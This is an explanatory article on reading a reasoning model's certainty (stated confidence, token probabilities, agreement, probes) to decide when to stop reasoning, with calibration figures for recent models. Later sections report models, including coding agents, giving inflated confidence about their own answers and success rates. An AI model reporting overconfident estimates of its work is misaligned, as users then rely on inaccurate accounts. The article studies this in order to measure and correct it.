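# Using a language model's own certainty to decide how much it should reason

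## When more reasoning is worth its cost

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a question in writing before it answers. This intermediate text is called a trace. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, cautions that "reasoning" is a technical term here and that the process should not be expected to work like human reasoning. Each trace covers a complete run on one question and ends in an answer. It consists of reasoning tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, which take time to generate and which providers bill like any other output. Traces range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

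One way to decide when a model should stop reasoning is to use its own certainty. A certainty signal is any number taken from the model that is meant to show how likely its answer is to be right, such as a percentage it states when asked or the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. Whether such signals are good enough depends on what they are used for.

### Fixed budgets and overthinking

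The controls in common use are less precise. Many models come with an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that makes the model reason less or more. The user chooses the setting before the model starts, and so before anyone can tell how hard the question will be. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every setting.

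A cap on tokens has the same defect. If every question gets 4,000 tokens, a sum that needs 200 may still use most of them, while a competition problem that needs 12,000 is cut off before the model finishes. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) ran a small reasoning model on 367 competition math problems. 44% of its traces hit a cap of 4,096 tokens, and 11% still hit a cap four times as large.

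Wasted reasoning on easy questions is called overthinking, which means that the model continues to reason after it could already have given the right answer. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. Asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview produced thirteen solutions in 901 tokens, although it had reached 5 after 39 tokens. On three sets of math problems, when the output of a model like this contained the right answer, the first solution was right more than 92% of the time.

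Newer models still keep reasoning after it stops improving their answers. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut traces from six open models roughly every 256 tokens, sampled sixteen answers at each cut, and found the earliest cut where accuracy reached its highest measured level. The traces averaged 8,281 reasoning tokens, and on average 64.3% of a trace came after that cut. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instead measures from the first point where the model's interim answer matches its final one, and reports that 41–52% of tokens came after it across five models.

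Both percentages were calculated with hindsight. While a trace is running, nobody can tell whether it has peaked or only levelled off before rising further, and a check that changes nothing on one question might catch an error on the next. The percentages therefore describe the benefit of a perfect stopping rule, and real rules will achieve less.

Overthinking can also lead a model to abandon a right answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. Some of that fall is an artifact of averaging, as a small example from Zhou and colleagues shows. Four traces are still running, and three of them hold a right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50%, even though no answer has changed. In experiments, Zhou and colleagues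 found that models rarely abandoned a right answer when they kept reasoning.

### The continue-or-stop rule

Suppose someone interrupts a trace and makes the model answer at once. The result is a trial answer, and it has some probability *p* of being right. Let *q* be the probability that the answer will be right if the model carries on to the end, *k* the number of tokens it can expect to use on the way, and λ the price of one token, in the same units as correctness. The value of further reasoning is *q* − *p*, the expected gain in correctness from continuing instead of answering now. The rule is to continue only if

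$$q - p > \lambda k$$

If a model's trial answer has a 0.70 probability of being right, and 2,000 more tokens would raise that to 0.74, the gain is four percentage points. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, the extra tokens subtract two points, so the model should continue. With a penalty ten times as large, they subtract twenty, so it should stop. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) trained stopping policies for one model with penalties between 0.0001 and 0.000001, and at zero, so these values are realistic. The correct penalty depends on how much a right answer is worth to the person who wants it, so it can't be found by examining the model.

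The rule requires both the probability that the current trial answer is right and the probability that the final answer will be right. Zhou and colleagues describe two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending in a right answer. The trial answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first trace and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping therefore raises the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points in the first trace and lowers it by 25 in the second, but a perfect forecast of the final outcome would be 50% for both. Tracking the forecast over time doesn't help either. An exact forecast already averages over everything the rest of the trace might do, so its expected next change is zero whether continuing helps or hurts.

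The idea is decades older than language models. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, find it in two independent works of 1968, one by Matheson, who borrowed from the theory of the value of information, and one by I. J. Good, who wanted to control search in chess. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory in a series of papers that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do, and its central quantity is the value of a computation. In the notation of De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, an agent with beliefs *b* that performs a computation *c*, and so arrives at new beliefs *b′*, can expect

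$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b']-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

The first term inside the brackets is the expected utility *U* of the best action under the new beliefs, and the second is the expected utility of the best action under the old beliefs. De Sabbata and colleagues apply this to language models by treating reasoning tokens as the computations and possible outputs as the actions.

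*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), which dates from 1990, turns this into a procedure for playing Othello. The program keeps performing the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost until no computation's expected benefit exceeds its cost, then makes the best move. Against a standard search six moves deep, it won six games out of eight while examining about a sixtieth as many positions. Eight games is a small sample, but the saving in positions is unlikely to be due to luck.

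Two consequences carry over to traces. A computation has value only if it might change the choice. Reasoning that can only confirm the present answer is worth nothing by this measure, however much it raises the model's certainty along the way, because the same answer is right exactly as often as before. (It may still be worth something to a user who wants the reassurance.)

A rule that considers only whether the *next* step is worth taking tends to stop too early, as Hay and colleagues point out, because changing an answer often takes several steps. They also prove that whenever this rule continues, the best possible rule does too, so its only error is stopping too early. For example, ten paragraphs of algebra may overturn an answer that one paragraph seldom would. The "expected gain" in the rule therefore has to cover the best way of continuing, including the option to stop a little later.

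The same decision arises inside neural networks, which pass each input through a series of layers or repeated steps. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) added a unit that learns when to halt, and penalized the network during training for the steps it took. Without a penalty, a network tends to keep computing for as long as it can. The penalty's weight had to be chosen by hand, and results were sensitive to it. Graves remarked that a more principled choice would require measuring time and error in a common unit, such as money.

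In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) had a language model produce each token from an intermediate layer, skipping the layers above, as soon as a confidence score passed a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of prompts so that, with high probability, the output would stay within a chosen distance of the full network's output. Generation ran up to three times faster. The method only compares a score with a cutoff, without assigning a penalty to computation or estimating what the skipped layers would have added. Most methods for stopping a reasoning trace have adopted this design.

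### "Stop when sure, continue when unsure"

A cutoff is practical because a certainty signal for the present answer takes little compute to obtain, while *q*, the chance of ending up right, depends on reasoning the model has not yet generated. Some researchers do try to estimate the gain from further reasoning directly. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2025) trains a small add-on to forecast the expected reward as a function of further reasoning tokens. The more common policy, which *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gives as the standard form, is to compute a certainty signal at each step and stop at the first step where it reaches a threshold.

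As a substitute for the continue-or-stop rule, this policy rests on an argument with four premises.

1. Certainty tracks correctness: answers with a high signal are right more often than answers with a low one.
2. It still does so in the middle of reasoning, when the answer is a trial answer and the trace is unfinished.
3. Low certainty marks questions on which more reasoning helps.
4. A threshold chosen on past questions holds on new ones.

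High certainty, when well founded, is a better reason to stop reasoning than low certainty is to continue. If an answer really has a 95% chance of being right, further reasoning can raise that chance by at most five percentage points, which is a sound reason to stop unless tokens cost very little. An answer with a 40% chance of being right leaves room for a gain of up to 60 points, but more reasoning may not improve it at all.

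Suppose the trial answer has that same 40% chance of being right on two questions. Another 2,000 tokens would raise the chance to 90% on the first question and leave it unchanged on the second. If using those tokens carries a ten-point penalty, continuing gains a net forty points on the first question and loses ten on the second. Any threshold on current certainty would give the same decision for both. Ehab and colleagues prove more generally that, for any factor, there is a stopping problem in which the best policy achieves more than that many times the value of the best fixed threshold, even when the probability that the current answer is right is known exactly. The theorem concerns constructed worst cases and gives no estimate of the loss on ordinary questions. It does show that a better certainty signal cannot make the third premise true, since that premise is more about the questions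 and the model's abilities than about the signal.

When a question is too hard for the model, its certainty fluctuates below the threshold until the reasoning budget runs out. The policy therefore uses the most computation on the questions where it helps least. Wang and colleagues address this by adding a second, lower threshold for abandoning such questions.

They also write that adaptive stopping "only converts the problem of setting a token budget into setting a threshold", and the new problem can be harder. The person paying can understand a budget of 4,000 tokens, but a threshold of 0.83 on an averaged log-probability means very little to them, and a different signal would need a different threshold. Adaptive stopping does distribute tokens better across questions, so it reaches the same overall accuracy with fewer tokens in total.

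### Measuring a certainty signal

Calibration and discrimination both matter in a certainty signal, and a signal can have one without the other. Calibration is how closely the model's reported certainty matches how often it is right. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% certainty are right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values.

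Ten answers are enough to show the difference. Six are right and four are wrong, and three signals score the same ten.

| Signal | Certainty on the six right answers (%) | Certainty on the four wrong answers (%) | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 90, 90, 90, 90, 50, 50 | 90, 50, 50, 50 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Flat | 60 on all six | 60 on all four | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
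| Inflated | 95 on all six | 85 on all four | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

**Expected calibration error** sorts the answers into groups of similar certainty, takes the gap between average certainty and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The mixed signal assigns 90% certainty to five answers, of which four (80%) are right, and 50% to five answers, of which two (40%) are right. Both gaps are 0.10, so the average is also 0.10. The result depends on the grouping. Putting all ten answers of the inflated signal into one wide group lowers its error from 0.37 to 0.31 without changing the signal.

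The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the certainty and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a constant certainty of 50% scores 0.25. For the mixed signal, the four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the wrong one at 90% contributes 0.81, and the five at 50% contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.10, which averages to 0.21 over the ten answers.

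**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The mixed signal orders 12 of them correctly, reverses 2 and ties on 10, so its AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

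The flat signal is perfectly calibrated, since it reports 60% for every answer and 60% of the answers are right. But it is useless for deciding when to stop, because any threshold stops on either all ten answers or none. The inflated signal is badly calibrated, with wrong answers at 85%, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. A threshold of 90% therefore stops on the six right answers and continues reasoning on the other four. Someone who treated its numbers as accurate probabilities and stopped at 80% would accept all four errors. The Brier score combines calibration and ranking, and it rates the flat signal above the inflated one, so it is a poor guide for choosing a signal to use with a threshold.

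Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. With enough past answers whose correctness is known, one can relabel the inflated signal's 95% as 100% and its 85% as 0%, which removes the calibration error on these ten answers. Relabeling cannot make the flat signal separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination therefore matters most for a threshold tuned on past answers. Calibration becomes essential when comparing certainty with a price per token, because *q* − *p* > λ*k* is meaningful only if *q* and *p* are real probabilities.

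A signal with a good AUROC can still be a poor guide to when to stop reasoning, because researchers usually compute AUROC across questions, while a stopping policy has to compare moments within one trace. A signal that stayed high throughout every easy question and low throughout every hard one could have an AUROC close to 1. It would help users choose which questions should get more reasoning, but it wouldn't help them decide when to stop.

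## How a model's certainty is read

Suppose a reasoning model is working out 127 × 46 and, partway through its trace, reaches the correct answer, 5842. An observer can measure the model's certainty at that moment in at least five ways. The observer can ask the model for a percentage, look up the probabilities it assigned to the digits of the answer, or look up the probabilities it assigned to every token of the trace. The observer can also run the question ten times and count how many runs agree, or train a small classifier on the model's activations.

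Strictly speaking, only the percentage is a self-report, because the model states it. An observer computes the other four measures from the model's outputs or internal states, and the model doesn't have to say anything about certainty. Because the percentage is text, the habits the model learned in training affect it as they affect the model's other text. The computed measures avoid those habits, but they usually capture something narrower than whether the answer is right.

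### Stated confidence

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a typical prompt, in which the model must give its best guess and then rate, from 0 to 1, how likely that guess is to be right. For the multiplication, the model might reply with 5842 and 0.95. With other prompts, the model gives a number from 0 to 100 or chooses a label such as "almost certain".

A model can state its confidence in very few tokens. In *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025), a model answering without reasoning used an average of 15 tokens for its answer and confidence together. A model normally states its confidence after it finishes reasoning. Getting it earlier requires interrupting the reasoning and adding a prompt such as "my confidence in the answer so far is", a phrase used in the training examples of *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and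 colleagues, 2026).

A variant called P(True) shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is true or false. The observer reads the probability of the token "True" rather than the verdict itself. Several tokens can express the same verdict, so *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "true", and does the same for "false". If the sums are 0.76 and 0.24, P(True) is 0.76, although the model would output only "True". A similar method works when the model states its confidence as a number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) weights each digit the model could have written by its probability, instead of using only the digit it wrote. Both variants ask the model to assess itself, but the observer computes the result from token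 probabilities and therefore needs access to them.

### Trial-answer confidence

To get a trial answer, the observer stops the trace, appends a fixed phrase such as "The final answer is", and lets the model complete it with the likeliest token at each step. Hosseini and colleagues define confidence in that answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If the answer has *n* tokens, and the model gives token *i* the probability *pᵢ* after the question, the unfinished trace and the earlier answer tokens, then

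$$c=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big)^{1/n}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

Suppose the model writes 5842 as two tokens, "584" and "2", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. Their product, 0.72, is the probability of the whole answer. The trial-answer confidence is the square root of 0.72, or about 0.85.

Taking the root stops long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.35, but their geometric mean is 0.9. However, one doubtful token can have little effect on a long answer's score. Nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.5 give a confidence of 0.92, even though the model would produce that exact answer less than half the time. Hosseini and colleagues warn against reading the score as a calibrated probability.

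Each check requires only the tokens of the trial answer, so the observer can repeat it often. Hosseini and colleagues measure the model's certainty just before every "Wait" in a trace, since models often write this word when they are about to reconsider.

The score also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt, using five open models and four sets of questions. The answers' average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of the answers changed too, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757, so rescaling the scores would not undo the effect. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. A threshold tuned with one phrase for forcing an answer may therefore be wrong for another. Kim and Kang tested models that answered without reasoning,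 and the effect could be weaker after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Token-level certainty

A language model picks every token from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. Token-level certainty measures how concentrated that distribution is. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, compare several measures, including these three, where *p₀* is the probability of the likeliest token, *p₁* that of the next likeliest, and so on down to the *K*-th:

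$$\text{self-certainty}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\log p_j$$

$$\text{negative entropy}=\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}p_j\log p_j$$

$$\text{maximum log probability}=\log p_0$$

A higher value means more certainty on all three scores. The scores below are for the last digit of 5842, first when the model is somewhat uncertain and then when it is nearly certain. *K* is 3 here to keep the arithmetic short, but Zhou, Zhu and colleagues mainly use 20.

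| Probabilities of the top three tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy | Maximum log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.71 | −0.61 | −0.22 |
| 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | 3.17 | −0.11 | −0.02 |

Self-certainty rises with a model's confidence even though it averages *negative* log probabilities. A confident model gives tiny probabilities to the tokens other than its top choice, and the negative logarithms of those probabilities are large. Self-certainty therefore depends mostly on the unlikely tokens, while the maximum log probability uses only the most likely one.

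The score for a trace is the average of the token scores *sₜ* over some set of positions *I*:

$$S=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t\in I}s_t$$

The average can cover the whole trace, its last stretch, or the window where the average is lowest. If it covers only the tokens of a trial answer, the exponential of the average maximum log probability equals the trial-answer confidence, because the model chose the most likely token at each step. The two signals therefore differ only in which tokens they cover.

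Token-level certainty requires no extra tokens and is available continuously. But it measures how predictable the text is, and text can be predictable for reasons unrelated to the answer. In all five models that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation scored higher on average than ordinary words. In words split into several tokens, the later pieces also scored higher than the first, since the beginning of a word largely determines its ending. A trace with 127 × 46 worked out in figures may therefore score higher than one with the same steps written in words. A simple correction, leaving out the later pieces of words and numbers, did not consistently improve the scores.

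### Agreement and semantic entropy

Agreement uses the randomness with which a model picks its tokens. The observer runs the same question *K* times and finds the most common answer, *â*. In the notation of Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, the agreement is

$$\mathrm{SC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat{a}]$$

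where the bracket counts 1 if sample *i* gave that answer and 0 otherwise. If seven of ten samples give 5842, two give 5742 and one gives 5832, the agreement is 0.7. The scale is coarse. Ten samples allow steps of 0.1, and two samples can only agree completely or not at all.

Counting matches is easy with numbers, but answers in words can differ in form while meaning the same thing. Semantic entropy handles this by counting meanings. The observer samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and takes the share *P(c)* of the samples that falls in each group *c*. The entropy of these shares is

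$$H=-\sum_{c}P(c)\log P(c)$$

Entropy is zero when all the samples agree and grows as they spread out, so low values mean high certainty. The ten answers to the multiplication have an entropy of 0.80, using natural logarithms. If the three wrong samples had all given the same number, it would be 0.61, and if they had all given different numbers, 0.94. Agreement is 0.7 in every case, but entropy also reflects whether the other samples share one answer or are scattered over several.

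Podolak and Verma generated ten answers per question and had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, group them by meaning. In their example, which asks where Charles Babbage was born, "Cambridge" and "Cambridge, UK" count as one answer. Five samples gave Cambridge and two gave London, where Babbage was actually born. Sampling shows which answer a model tends to give and how consistently, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

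The compute needed for repeated sampling depends on how much the model writes per sample. Podolak and Verma sampled ten short answers without reasoning, which took about 218 tokens in total, roughly fourteen times as many as one answer with a stated confidence. A reasoning model writes a complete trace for every sample, and Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each. If a question normally takes 8,000 tokens, nine additional samples add 72,000.

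Sampling whole traces also gives no measure of certainty until they finish. A version that uses less compute samples several trial answers from a single unfinished trace, as Guan and colleagues did at each of their cuts. However, this measures how much the answers agree given that trace's reasoning so far. If the trace contains an early mistake, such as a dropped carry, all its trial answers may share the error and agree perfectly, whereas fresh traces might have avoided it.

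### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. *LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) builds one in four steps.

1. They let the model produce full traces on math problems with known answers, and mark every "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively".
2. At each mark they cut the trace, force a trial answer, and label it right or wrong.
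3. They record the model's activations at the marked token in three layers, two in the middle of the network and the last one, and join them into one long list of numbers.
4. They train a small two-layer network to predict the label from that list.

While the model works on a new question, the probe reads the activations at each such word and estimates *p* in the continue-or-stop rule, the probability that stopping there would give a right answer. The model doesn't have to produce a trial answer at this stage, so the probe adds no tokens and very little computation. Most of the computation happens earlier, when the training traces are generated and labeled.

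What a probe measures depends on its labels. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained their probes to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree, rather than whether an answer was correct. On factual questions, at the earliest layer where each probe became informative, it did no better in nine of eleven cases than a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question. Such a probe may have learned which kinds of question are hard, without detecting anything about the model's progress on the particular question.

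The table compares the five signals, with an assumed value for the probe.

| Signal | Reading for 127 × 46 | Access needed | Extra tokens | When available | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% | Text | About a dozen | After the answer, or at an interruption | What the model reports when asked |
| Trial-answer confidence | 0.85 | Token probabilities and control of the trace | A few per check | At any interruption | How predictable the answer is from the text before it |
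| Token-level certainty | −0.22 at the last digit | Token probabilities | None | At every token | How concentrated the next-token predictions are |
| Agreement | 0.7 | Text | One full trace per additional sample | When the samples finish | How consistently the model reaches the same answer |
| Probe | 0.8 | Internal activations | None once trained | At chosen tokens | Whatever its labels recorded, usually correctness |

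The readings are on different scales, so 0.85 in one row does not mean more certainty than 0.7 in another. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) notes that neither stated confidence nor sampling gives trustworthy probabilities with little compute.

### How far uttered and computed certainty agree

If all five signals reflected one underlying certainty, they would rise and fall together across questions. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with factual and math questions on five small Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with the computed signals. Its rank correlation with the probe's output was 0.086, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship. The probe and the sampled answers agreed moderately in most settings, but this is weak evidence of a shared certainty because the researchers had trained the probe to predict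 disagreement among samples.

Recalibrating the signals separately for each model and question set raised the correlation between stated confidence and the probe to 0.83. That figure is misleading because recalibration moves every signal toward the model's average accuracy on each set, so most of the correlation reflects differences in difficulty between the sets.

The correlation was low partly because the stated numbers barely varied. Of 15,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The wording of the request also mattered. Ghosh and colleagues also had the models choose one of five labels, or decide whether to answer or pass under a rule that penalized wrong answers. The numerical ratings had a correlation of 0.126 with the labels and −0.069 with the decisions. Models still passed 27% of the time when they had rated their confidence at 90 or higher. *Different Facets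 of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar split. In situations that called for uncertainty, a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. "Stated confidence" therefore covers several different signals, and a result for one prompt may not hold for another.

The gap also appears in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, so it is not just a matter of small models being bad at reporting on themselves. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines where that model's stated confidence comes from. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations just after the end of the answer explained 38%. The researchers then copied those activations from a question with low stated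 confidence into the run for a question with high stated confidence. The model's stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Stated confidence therefore draws on an internal assessment that forms around the end of the answer, before the model is asked how confident it is, and token probabilities capture little of this assessment.

Podolak and Verma reach a different conclusion for DeepSeek R1-32B. Without reasoning, its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it improved as they forced the model to reason for longer. A second model could reconstruct similar confidence values from the trace alone. Podolak and Verma infer that R1-32B has no hidden sense of certainty, and that its stated confidence only summarizes the alternatives it wrote down. The copying experiment suggests that this is too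 strong as a general claim, since Gemma had an internal assessment without any written reasoning. Both processes may operate, with a rough assessment at first and a better-informed one once the trace has explored some alternatives. If so, a percentage requested very early in a trace deserves less trust than one requested later.

It is also unclear whether the internal assessment is about correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across four reasoning models and four question sets, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median difference of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities showed no such difference. In models without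 reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but predicted correctness no better than chance.

Stated confidence therefore seems to measure, in part, how ready a model is to commit to its answer. This is a problem when confidence is used to decide when to stop reasoning, because a model can be ready to commit to an answer that more reasoning would have corrected.

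Kumaran treats answer-token probabilities as only a partial signal in reasoning models, because the uncertainty is spread over the whole trace. If "5842" already appears three times in the trace, the model will give it a probability close to 1 when writing the answer, however poor the reasoning was. So a low correlation between the certainty a model states and the certainty computed from its token probabilities does not show which of the two is inaccurate.

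### What users of closed models can read

Three of the five signals require access that the providers of closed models often withhold. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) points out that some closed models do return token probabilities, but reasoning models often don't. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message for GPT-5 models, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". ("Logprobs" are the logarithms of token probabilities.) In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtains them from these two models, but with the reasoning effort set to "none", so there is no reasoning trace to stop.

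The reasoning itself is often hidden too. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw reasoning of Claude models. Users can request a summary written by a different model, but the newest models omit it by default. An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

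Without access to the raw reasoning trace, a user can't cut it at a chosen point and force a trial answer. Adding text to the trace doesn't work either, because Anthropic's system ignores any text added to a block of hidden reasoning that a developer sends back. The user also can't use probes, which require access to the model's activations.

That leaves stated confidence and agreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists both as needing only text, with one run for stated confidence and *k* runs for agreement. Anthropic bills for the full reasoning even when it is hidden, so a user who checks agreement among ten samples pays for ten reasoning traces. Both signals arrive after the reasoning has ended, so they can't save any of its tokens, but they can help the user decide whether to pay for another attempt. A user might ask at a low effort setting and repeat the question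 at a higher one if the stated confidence is low, but the second run starts from the beginning and the user pays for both.

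## Whether certainty separates right answers from wrong ones

The first premise behind "stop when sure, continue when unsure" is that a model is right more often when its certainty is high. This is easiest to test on finished answers, because anyone with an answer key can check whether the more certain answers are more often correct.

Evidence since 2022 has shown that a language model's certainty at least partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that models can express calibrated confidence when prompted the right way, and Tian and colleagues (2023) got meaningful estimates by asking for a probability. According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, though less so in more capable models. Podolak and Verma repeat an example from Xiong's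 work in which a model answered "A" with 100% confidence and, when asked again, "B" with 95%. These numbers can't both be probabilities of being right, since only one answer is correct.

### Calibration figures for recent models

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, and reported calibration errors above 70% for every model tested. It used the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which groups answers by certainty as expected calibration error does, but squares the gaps between certainty and accuracy before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

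Part of that result comes from the choice of questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer, so the set consisted largely of those models' failures. Even a model that was well calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on a selection of its own mistakes. Later models weren't used in the selection, so their figures are fairer. The table gives figures for six of them from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard as of November 2026. The last column is 100 minus the accuracy, which is roughly the calibration error a model would have if it reported 100% confidence in every answer.

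| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always 100% confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 92 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did only slightly better than a model that claimed certainty every time. The last column also matters for comparisons over time. When Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was updated in August 2025, its most accurate entry had 25% accuracy and a calibration error of 50. The most accurate entry in November 2026 had 55% accuracy and an error of 39. The error fell because the newer entry got more questions right. Constant certainty would have given an error of about 75 at the older entry's accuracy and 45 at the newer one's, so the newer entry is closer to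 constant certainty. Other entries do show real improvement in calibration, including one with 46.5% accuracy and an error of only 20.

Some of the remaining error may come from mistakes in the answer key. According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article, an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. When the listed answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the correct one is marked wrong.

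The same model can get quite different results on easier questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% correctly and tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Its stated confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%.

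Calibration describes a model on a particular set of questions, so a figure from one set is a poor guide to another. An average over a whole set can also hide calibration errors at high certainty, which do the most damage when a rule stops the model's reasoning once it is sure. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the same overall calibration error, 0.12, but at the highest confidence level GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 and Gemini's was still 0.12. A stopping rule with a high threshold would therefore be much safer with GPT-5.2.

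A later OpenAI model did poorly at high confidence on another task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions for which they had to find evidence. When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98, but only 81% were right. A threshold of 90 would have let through the 22 wrong ones, which were most of its errors. Lower confidence was informative, since four of the five answers it rated between 60 and 90 were wrong, but the model rarely gave such ratings. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely and was only mildly overconfident in the same condition.

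Coding agents have a more serious problem, because their confidence barely separates successes from failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three models attempted 100 programming tasks and then estimated the chance that each solution worked. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average and succeeded on 35%, Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded on 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%. The estimates for successes and failures overlapped almost completely, so recalibration can't separate them.

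Models often give right and wrong answers the same confidence, partly because they reuse a few numbers. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, measured how many different confidence values a model effectively uses, giving rare values less weight. Models that stated their confidence as text effectively used fewer than ten, even before any training on the task.

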